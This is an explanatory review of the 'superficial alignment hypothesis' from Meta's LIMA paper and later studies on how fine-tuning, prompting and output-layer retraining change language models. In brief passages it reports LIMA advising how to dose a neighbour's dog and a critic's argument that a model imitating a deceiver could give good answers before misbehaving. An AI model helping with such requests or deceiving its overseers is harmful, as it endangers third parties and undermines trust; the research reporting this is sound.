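# LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis and how it held up

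## What did LIMA do, and what did it claim?

In May 2023, researchers at Meta and three universities presented LIMA, a large language model whose name is short for "Less Is More for Alignment". They started from LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), and trained it further on only 1,000 examples of a prompt with a good response. Human judges then compared LIMA's answers with those of commercial chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, on 43% of the prompts. The researchers concluded that a language model learns nearly everything it knows before anyone starts turning it into an assistant, and they called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

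### Training an assistant in early 2023

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a vast body of text, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant.

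Fine-tuning, the simpler kind of post-training, continues next-token prediction on example prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The assistant then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers often call both methods alignment. LIMA uses the word to mean making a model answer as a helpful assistant, which doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

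Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) noted in *LIMA* that developers were fine-tuning models on datasets of several million examples and using RLHF that drew on millions of interactions with human annotators. They wanted to know how much of the final result came from that effort and how much from pretraining.

### The hypothesis and its three claims

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining. Alignment then shows the model which of the many formats it has already seen it should use when it answers people. A base model has been trained on encyclopedia articles, forum arguments, recipes and computer code, and it can continue text in any of these styles. According to the hypothesis, fine-tuning selects one style, that of a helpful assistant, and whatever the assistant then tells the user was already in the base model.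 Zhou and colleagues added the corollary that, if alignment is largely about style, developers could sufficiently tune a base model "with a rather small set of examples".

LIMA makes three claims, and later evidence bears on them differently. The knowledge claim is that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and capabilities. The style claim is that alignment mainly teaches style and format. The small-data claim is that a small set of examples is therefore enough to align a model.

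If a small set of good examples is sufficient, that gives some support to both the knowledge claim and the style claim, but it doesn't prove either, because a model might also learn something new from few examples. A failure would cast doubt on at least one of the claims. The wording is also loose, since the paper doesn't quantify "almost entirely" or define when a model is "sufficiently" tuned.

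### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the responses to share a consistent style. They took three quarters of the examples from websites and wrote or edited the rest.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
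| Reddit stories (r/WritingPrompts) | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |

Stack Exchange is a family of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to cooking. The team took highly rated questions and the top answer to each, if it scored at least 10. They then filtered out answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. From wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, they used each title as the prompt and the article as the response, and changed the usual opening "This article" to "The following answer". Reddit users tend to reward jokes over help, so the team picked the Reddit stories by hand.

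The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves and kept the responses to one pattern, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of these prompts asked for something toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered them with full or partial refusals that explained why. The full set came to about 750,000 tokens, close to half of them from wikiHow's long articles.

LIMA was trained for 15 epochs, or passes through the examples. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. A rise normally means the model has begun to memorise its examples, and is the usual signal to stop training. But LIMA's answers improved as its perplexity rose, so the researchers picked a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, based on its answers to 50 further prompts. The final model therefore depended partly on those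 prompts and the researchers' judgement, as well as on the 1,000 training examples.

### The comparison with other chatbots

The test set had 300 prompts. Seventy came from Reddit, and 230 from a second group of the paper's own authors, who had been in what the paper admits was significant contact with the group that wrote training examples. Five other models answered the same prompts in April 2023:

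- Alpaca 65B, which the team made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA base model on 52,000 examples
- DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF
- Google's Bard
- Anthropic's Claude, whose training used feedback from an AI model
- GPT-4

For each prompt, crowd workers compared two responses and marked one as significantly better, or neither. The paper's headline figures combine LIMA's wins with the ties. Cleo Nardo, who criticised the paper in a post called *MetaAI* on the discussion forum LessWrong, listed the wins and losses separately. The remaining comparisons were ties.

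| Rival | LIMA won | Tie | LIMA lost | Won or tied | Nardo's estimate for LIMA without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 29% |

The paper's 46% for LIMA against Claude consists of 24% wins and 22% ties, and Claude won the other 54%. Counting the ties for Claude instead makes it equal or better on 76% of the prompts. A tie meant only that the judge found neither response significantly better, which is a weaker verdict than "equivalent", the word in the paper's abstract. The last column is Nardo's estimate of how often LIMA would win if every judge had to choose. It treats the judges' strength of preference as a bell curve, with the ties as a band in the middle.

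Even so, these are good results for 1,000 examples, though how far they support the hypothesis depends on which model LIMA is compared with. Only Alpaca shares LIMA's base model, so only in that comparison can the difference come from the fine-tuning data alone. LIMA's 1,000 carefully prepared examples beat 52,000 that earlier researchers had produced largely by automatic means, which is real evidence for the small-data claim. The win over DaVinci003 is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found it striking because DaVinci003 had gone through RLHF, but DaVinci003 also had a different base model, and the study included no version of LLaMA 65B with RLHF. The losses to GPT-4 and Claude are ambiguous for the same reason, since either better pretraining or better post-training would explain them.

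The judging was fairly sound. On a shared sample of 50 comparisons, crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when only one of two judges calls a tie. GPT-4 also judged all the pairs, with similar results, and chose LIMA's response over its own on 19% of the prompts. The researchers then graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's, and rated half excellent and six as failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed.

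### Which properties of the data mattered

To find out why so few examples had worked, the team fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

More varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but more data did not. With 2,000 examples from each source, Stack Exchange's mixed questions gave clearly better results than wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, although the researchers acknowledged that the two sites may differ in other ways. Filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by about half a point. Grades stayed flat when the researchers repeatedly doubled the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the starting size.

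That plateau is the paper's best-known finding after the human study, but it shows only that adding more data from the same source brings little, since all the added data came from one source. The grading scale could also help explain the plateau. Its instructions separated a 6 from a 5 mainly by organisation, and the description of a 6 mentioned headings, bullet points and numbered lists. A model can learn to lay out an answer from few examples, after which a grader following those instructions would have little further improvement to reward. Later work also cast doubt on the need for hand-picking. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. Models tuned on them consistently beat models tuned on more carefully selected data, including LIMA's, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges.

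Two smaller experiments fit the style claim better than anything else in the paper. LIMA's training set contained no conversations of more than one turn, and in 6 of 10 live chats the model stopped following instructions within three exchanges. The team then wrote or adapted 30 dialogues and fine-tuned LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The early model also struggled with requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. After the team added six examples, it produced a marketing plan with the required sections, although none of the six was a marketing plan. Zhou and colleagues take the dialogue result to mean that the model could already hold a conversation and the examples made it do so dependably. That seems more plausible than 30 dialogues teaching the ability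 from nothing, though ten chats are a small sample.

LIMA was weaker on safety. The researchers judged 80% of its answers to 30 sensitive test prompts safe, but only 6 of the 10 answers to prompts with malicious intent. LIMA refused some openly malicious requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, but did worse when the bad intent was only implied. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for its use. The researchers conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response.

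### The early critique

Nardo liked the hypothesis but found the evidence weak. Nardo objected to the ties, but a bigger complaint was that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks. These are fixed test sets that let researchers compare models, such as MMLU for general knowledge or TruthfulQA for common falsehoods. Nardo argued that users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write code that does what they asked, and that a vote between two answers is a poor measure of that. Nardo made the same point in a separate comment about the 43% figure.

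Commenters on the post objected. One thought human evaluation was generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks contain faulty items. The same commenter said GPT-4 was the toughest comparison anyone could have chosen. Another said MMLU measures capability, which alignment training was very unlikely to improve. Nardo agreed that MMLU doesn't test alignment. But the second commenter's point is close to the knowledge claim itself, and scoring LIMA and its base model on the same benchmarks would have tested that claim directly. Later researchers did run benchmarks on models tuned with LIMA's data.

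Nardo's other main objection concerned what RLHF is for. He argues in *MetaAI* that its purpose is to make harmful, false or abusive output rare, not to win preference votes. A chatbot that wrote slightly better answers but abused the user one time in ten would do well in LIMA's study and still be the worse product. Nardo overstates the case, since developers also use RLHF to make answers more helpful, but the study barely tested reliability. Its safety check does not make up for this. Most of the test prompts came from the authors, and people are poor at finding flaws in their own systems. The rival chatbots answered the same 30 sensitive prompts as part of the 300, but the paper reports a safety score only for LIMA, so readers cannot tell whether 80% was good for the time.

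Nardo also doubted on theoretical grounds that a small set of examples could ever make a model safe. A base model has learned to imitate every kind of writer, including deceivers. A deceiver would also write a thousand good answers before misbehaving, so fine-tuning on those answers can't rule the deceiver out. Nardo offered this as a personal opinion, without experiments. One commenter replied that the hypothesis was never meant to rule anything out. Nardo answered that, according to the corollary, the model would be sufficiently tuned, but conceded that LIMA might count 80% safe responses as sufficient. Another commenter thought the problem was the word "alignment". A developer may be content if 99.7% of a chatbot's answers are good, but someone worried about catastrophe wants to know how likely it is that the model will never fail for any user.

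### What Meta did next

In July 2023, two months after LIMA, Meta published *Llama 2*, the report on its next family of models, which included an assistant called Llama 2-Chat. For fine-tuning, its developers set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used fewer but better ones that they had commissioned, which improved results notably. They called this finding "similar in spirit" to that of Zhou and colleagues. They used more examples than LIMA did, though, judging that tens of thousands were enough and stopping at 27,540.

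Meta compared 180 human-written responses with the fine-tuned model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. Paying people to write more seemed a poor use of money, so Meta collected preferences instead. Annotators compared pairs of responses for helpfulness or for safety, in weekly batches, producing 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every fine-tuning example. Adding public datasets roughly doubled that total.

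Meta's own product supported the small-data claim for fine-tuning, though with 27 times as much data as LIMA, and its developers clearly did not think fine-tuning was enough. This is little evidence about the knowledge claim, because a million comparisons might teach a model new abilities or might mostly change its manner and caution.

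## Does alignment tuning change only the style of a model's answers?

Meta released Llama 2 both as a base model and as the tuned Llama 2-Chat, so researchers could see where the two models' answers differ. Comparing them tests the style claim more directly than a vote between chatbots built on different base models. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the models token by token and concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant.

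### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues gave the tuned model 1,000 prompts and had it write each answer by always choosing the token it rated most probable. They then went back through the answer. At each position, they showed the base model the prompt and everything the tuned model had written so far, and the base model ranked all possible next tokens by probability. The rank of the token that the tuned model had actually chosen put the position in one of three classes:

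- Unshifted (rank 1): both models would write the same token.
- Marginal (rank 2 or 3): the base model could easily have written this token.
- Shifted (rank 4 or below): the base model would probably have written something else.

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, so 92.2% were among the base model's top three choices. The shifted share was similarly low for two other pairs of base and fine-tuned models, in which the fine-tuning did not include RLHF.

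Most of the shifted tokens were words such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, these included the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. The shifts also clustered near the start of answers. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five, and the two models grew more alike as the answer went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could finish the answer fluently.

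Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports similar evidence. A few stylistic tokens from a small tuned model were enough to steer a 70-billion-parameter base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of tuned models.

### What the token count leaves out

In this test, the base model only predicts each next token of an answer written by the tuned model. By the two-hundredth token, it can draw on the previous 199, and if the tuned model has already picked a sound method and set out the first steps, the next token is much easier to predict. Agreement late in an answer therefore shows that the base model can follow a good answer, but not that it can produce one. Lin and colleagues argue that the right opening triggers knowledge the base model already has. That is convincing for a question about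 a dog breed, but less so for a calculation in which each step depends on the last.

The percentages also give every token the same weight, even though one token can make an answer wrong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. On its own, the base model adds the three prices and answers $203. The tuned model works out $204, $160 and $330 and adds them correctly to get $694. The two models disagree on 15 tokens in this answer, and most of these affect only the wording, such as "find" where the base model would have put "solve". But one is the first digit of the total, where the base model's top choice is 8, which would make the total $894.

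This counts as one disagreement among 15 tokens. It might not even count as a shift under Lin and colleagues' method, which would class the position as marginal if 6 was the base model's second or third choice.

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had the base version of Llama-2-70B write answers, but the much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat supplied the next word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a probability below 40%. The small model contributed roughly a tenth of the text, mostly openings, list numbers and linking phrases. Together they solved 46.2% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, close to the tuned 70B model's 48.5%. Alone, the large base model solved 10.0% and the small tuned model 25.5%.

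In one problem, a girl eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. The base model wrote 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With help, it began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct total, 6.

This is good evidence for the knowledge claim, since the small model could not have solved most of these problems itself. In further tests on another model family, a larger helper improved results only slightly, while a larger base model improved them a lot. Part of the gain comes from how the answers were scored. Fei and colleagues took the last number in each response as the answer, so a base model that answers correctly and then writes itself another question can be marked wrong. The result also makes the style claim less clear, because a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step" counts as stylistic in any token count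 but can decide whether the answer is right.

### Replacing tuning with a prompt

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that sets the style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before every user's question. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. This is in-context learning, which steers a model with examples in its prompt, without changing its weights.

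The team wrote the three answers in ChatGPT's style. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, goes through numbered points and ends with a short summary. One question is about renewable energy, and another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In the answer, the team refuses, explains why and suggests better ways to deal with the friend.

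GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement on 800 prompts, and ChatGPT scored safety on another 200. Mistral's base model, Mistral-7B, averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while the company's tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's full tuning with RLHF. For the weaker Llama-2-7B, the tuned version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33. Tuning seems to have done harm in one case, where Mistral's tuned model denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the base model with URIAL correctly said that it had.

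These are striking results for three examples, but the test favored the method. The researchers built the test set themselves and wrote the examples with the kind of polish that language-model judges tend to reward. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, cites evidence that models judging safety rely too much on surface cues. Human judges did agree with the GPT-based verdicts in 87.8% of paired comparisons, so the scores are still informative. Lin and colleagues also acknowledged that untuned models with URIAL were weak at mathematics and coding, and that tuning might still be necessary there.

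### The retest

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models and on MT-Bench, an established benchmark. Each MT-Bench conversation has a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' prompts had come from MT-Bench. The table shows five of the nine pairs of models.

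| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
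| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL's average score was lower than the official tuned model's in all nine pairs. It scored higher on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, the two base models on which it had beaten the official versions in the original study. With the next release of Mistral-7B, the tuned model's average rose by 0.8 points, while URIAL's fell. So URIAL's early success was probably due in part to the modest official tuning of 2023.

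URIAL did worst on the second turn, partly because its prompt contains no example of a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar jump after adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data.

Much of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, which govern how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. URIAL always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings and no examples, the second Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 in the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This weakens the case for the prompt but supports the hypothesis, because the base model followed instructions tolerably well without tuning or examples. One thing tuning adds is reliability, since the base model's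 answers got worse under looser settings while the tuned model's stayed good under all of them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the model was taking from the examples. When they deleted URIAL's three questions and kept only the answers, the second Mistral-7B scored 6.94, almost the same as with the full examples. Pairing each question with an answer to a different question of the same kind lowered the score to 6.24. Using answers from a different kind of task, which had the wrong style as well as the wrong content, lowered it to 4.13. These results partly fit the style claim. But when the team used six examples with Llama-3.1-8B, mismatched answers of the same kind cut the score from 7.81 to 5.49, so content mattered too.

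Prompting did better when Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same small set of good examples. In the first turn of a conversation, prompting and fine-tuning performed almost identically on Mistral-7B with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead with between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. But prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning was clearly better in the second turn, even though all its training examples had only one turn. The model had evidently learned something from these single-turn examples that carried over to two-turn conversations.

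### Can a base model give the same answers?

Two models can get the same score while giving different answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the answers themselves, using 7B models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and two sets of open-ended questions. On controversial questions, Llama 2's base model usually argued either yes or no, and its answer could change from one attempt to the next. The tuned model usually presented both sides in one longer answer. Points that only the base model made tended to come from unhelpful answers. Tuning therefore changed which points appeared together as well as the tone, but Lake and colleagues found little sign that it removed useful information.

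They then tried to get the tuned model's answers out of the base model by prompting alone. They took five answers from the base model, found the one closest to the tuned model's answer and measured the word overlap between the two, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary. With the best prompts, the overlap was 0.33 on one set of questions, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers by the tuned model to the same question. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

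Lake and colleagues count this as further evidence for the hypothesis. But the best prompts included a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce, which weakens this evidence. Writing up an answer from a summary shows that the model has the necessary language and perhaps the background knowledge, but not that it would have chosen those points itself. Comparing the best of five attempts with an average also favors the hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might behave differently, and their questions rarely called for exact reasoning.

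### Retraining only the output layer

To measure how much of alignment is superficial, Chen and colleagues call a change superficial if adjusting the model's last layer, the matrix *W*, can produce it. The earlier layers combine information from all the preceding tokens into a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, and *W* turns *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, *Wh*. Adjusting *W* therefore affects which words come out but not how the model processes the text. This definition of superficial is disputed.

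They froze all the other layers of the base model and added a trainable correction to *W*, so the scores became (*W* + Δ*W*)*h*. They then trained Δ*W* to make the base model's next-token probabilities match the tuned model's as closely as possible. The table shows the results for two sizes of Llama 2, alongside URIAL and fine-tuning on LIMA's data. An answer counts as harmful if a GPT judge gave it the worst of five grades.

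| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K solved (7B / 13B) | TruthfulQA, true and informative (7B / 13B) | Harmful answers (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% / 6.6% | 34% / 23% | 66% / 80% |
| With URIAL | 4.9% / 17.7% | 41% / 50% | 7% / 5% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% / 11.4% | 42% / 51% | 84% / 82% |
| Retrained output layer | 14.0% / 22.6% | 66% / 55% | 0% / 0% |
| Official chat model | 23.0% / 32.4% | 68% / 71% | 0% / 0% |

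The new output layer recovered all of the measured safety gain and, on average, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. The bakery problem illustrates the remaining gap in mathematics. The base model with the retrained layer sets out the problem like the tuned model and gets all three subtotals right, but adds them up incorrectly to $894. In another problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The retrained model explains its method neatly but answers 180 metres, the distance for one session, while the tuned model correctly answers 540.

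These percentages depend on the model. On a later Mistral-7B, the output layer recovered only about a quarter of the gain in mathematics but almost all of the gain in safety. Chen and colleagues also drew their training questions from the same four benchmarks as the test questions, though no question was in both sets. The layer was therefore trained on the tuned model's answers to the same kinds of task, which probably improved its results. Even so, it did not recover a large part of the gain in mathematics, which is the best evidence in this group of studies that tuning changes more than style.

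Fine-tuning on LIMA's data raised the 7B model's rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84% and left the 13B model's rate about the same. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples were refusals, so the data most likely taught these models to answer whatever they were asked. The same data reduced harmful answers from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, but it made both less accurate in mathematics.

### Is safety training shallow?

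If changing only the last layer can reproduce all of a model's refusals, safety may be the most superficial part of alignment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) supports this view by finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, and connects this to LIMA's hypothesis. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, go further by proposing a version of the hypothesis for safety alone. They assume the model can already fulfil a harmful request, and suggest that safety training teaches it to choose between complying and refusing, along with a few standard ways to refuse. Their version is easier to defend than LIMA's because it assumes the model already has the knowledge it needs.

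Studies of models' internals support the hypothesis only in part. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced where base and tuned models store simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The locations were nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in Llama-3.1-8B, which strongly supports the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. The models' internal signals for true and false statements were also very similar. But the signal for refusing a request differed between base and tuned models, and the base model's version had only limited effect in the tuned one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that safety training shifts probabilities across the whole vocabulary, though incompletely.

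These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, which shows that a shallow change is enough to produce the refusals. Du and colleagues' experiment shows that actual post-training changed something deeper. The effects of alignment tuning can also persist after the aligned behaviour is lost. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models that had lost this behaviour in later training relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

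Chen and colleagues' safety test was also fairly easy, since its 100 prompts were openly harmful questions. In LIMA's own safety check, the model did worst on prompts that only implied bad intent. Recognising such a request requires inferring what the user wants, and a new output layer can't add that ability if the base model lacks it.

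## Are a thousand examples enough for mathematics, reasoning and new facts?

Chen and colleagues' retrained output layer fell well short of the fully tuned model in mathematics, which suggests that the superficial alignment hypothesis is weakest there. Mathematics is also easier to test than conversation, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) measured how scores on mathematics and other checkable tasks change as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, and concluded that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best. The study came from Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

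### How scores grow with more examples

The team fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families separately for each task. They used 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the training data allowed. The mathematics examples came from GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. The other tasks were coding, following detailed instructions, and answering questions that take more than one step. For example, to name the government post later held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, a model must first work out that the actress was Shirley Temple.

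Scores rose on every task, roughly following a power law:

*P* = *a* × *D*^(1/*b*)

Here *P* is the percentage score and *D* is the number of examples. The team fitted the constants *a* and *b* for each model and task, and a larger *b* means a flatter curve. For Llama-3-8B in mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66, so 1,000 examples should give 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or about 48%. The measured score was 46.5%. Doubling the data multiplies the score by about 1.09, so doubling the score takes about 200 times as many examples.

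The percentages in this table come from the formula, using the team's constants for mathematics.

| Base model | *a* | *b* | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.14 | 4.97 | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.21 | 5.47 | 10% | 15% | 22% |

The table is strong evidence against the small-data claim for mathematics, since all three models improve a lot when trained on more than 1,000 examples. Leaked test questions don't explain the rise, because Llama-3-8B showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems. But pretraining also matters a lot. Llama-3-8B scores higher with 100 examples than Llama-2-7B, a model of nearly the same size, does with 7,500.

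The formula describes only the range that the team tested. For Llama-3-8B in mathematics, it predicts impossible scores of over 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. It also fits less well on the multi-step questions, where it predicts 28% for 1,000 examples but the team measured 36%, on a test of only 100 questions.

Some tasks gain much less from extra data. In coding, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 raises Llama-3-8B's score only from about 33% to 40%. The choice of data can matter more than the amount. In instruction following, the formula gives about 46% for 100 examples from the Conifer dataset, whose prompts contain many constraints, and about the same for 5,000 examples from Dolly, whose prompts are much plainer. This fits LIMA's emphasis on careful selection, although Conifer's prompts also resemble the test more closely.

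### Preference votes and right answers

The team then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics examples from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time. It must therefore have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems.

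Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a single preference vote can be misleading for reasoning tasks. Their judge, GPT-4o, probably liked the fuller, more conversational answers. The mathematics version writes a terse series of sub-questions and calculations because its training examples do. The judge doesn't always favor style over accuracy, though. On the multi-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. Their conclusion is still a serious problem for LIMA's evaluation, which relied on single preference votes. LIMA's test prompts were mostly open-ended, and the manner of an answer to such prompts is part of its quality, so the human study is still evidence that people found LIMA helpful, but not that it could reason well.

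The comparison is also somewhat unfair to LIMA, because the GSM8K examples matched the test in both subject and format. It shows that 1,000 general examples are a poor way to improve a model's mathematics. But 1,000 suitable examples produced a large gain, with more than three times the score of LIMA's set.

### Errors of format and errors of reasoning

To see what the extra examples improved, the team had GPT-4o label the wrong answers from the base version of Llama-3-8B and from versions tuned on 100, 1,000 and all available examples. GPT-4o checked each answer separately for errors in format, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

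The levelling off is good evidence that a model picks up a format quickly, but it doesn't explain the later gains. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute them to better reasoning, because total errors closely tracked reasoning errors, with an r² of 0.98 in mathematics (1 would be a perfect correlation). But the r² for format errors was almost as high, at 0.93, and with only four versions of the model, any two kinds of error that both fall will correlate strongly. The timing is better evidence, since format can't explain gains made after format errors stopped falling.

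Even so, a model that reasons better after tuning may not have gained a new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". If a base model sets up a certain kind of problem correctly in one attempt out of three, and tuning raises that to two out of three, the score doubles even though the model could already do it some of the time. Rising scores therefore count against the small-data claim much more than against the knowledge claim.

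Raghavendra and colleagues also test a stricter hypothesis than LIMA's. They take the small-data claim to mean that a few examples can "saturate" performance on a task, whereas LIMA's claim was that a few examples can tune a model "sufficiently". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection, that these critics assume a model's score on a task should level off quickly if the model already has the knowledge for it.

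### Teaching a model the news

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the knowledge claim more directly with 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each event. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question asked which artist had that song, and the multi-step question asked who the artist's father is.

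They compared the base model with a version they had first tuned on older multi-step questions. They gave each model the news either by fine-tuning it on the direct questions and their answers or by describing the event in the prompt.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Question | Without the news | After fine-tuning on the news | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
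| Base | Multi-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Tuned for reasoning | Direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Tuned for reasoning | Multi-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on the news raised the reasoning-tuned model's score on the multi-step questions by 28 points, to 55%, and the base model's by 25 points, to 37%. Raghavendra and colleagues take the tuned model's higher final score to mean that reasoning training helps a model absorb and use new facts. But the tuned model was already 15 points ahead before either model had seen the news, so fine-tuning on it widened the gap by only 3 points.

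The results with the event in the prompt are more convincing, because the tuned model gained 44 points and the base model only 22. Part of that difference may come from learning to answer questions in an orderly way. With the event in the prompt, tuning the base model on LIMA's examples raised its score from 34% to 48%, still far below the other tuned model's 71%. Practice with multi-step questions evidently helped in a way that general assistant training did not.

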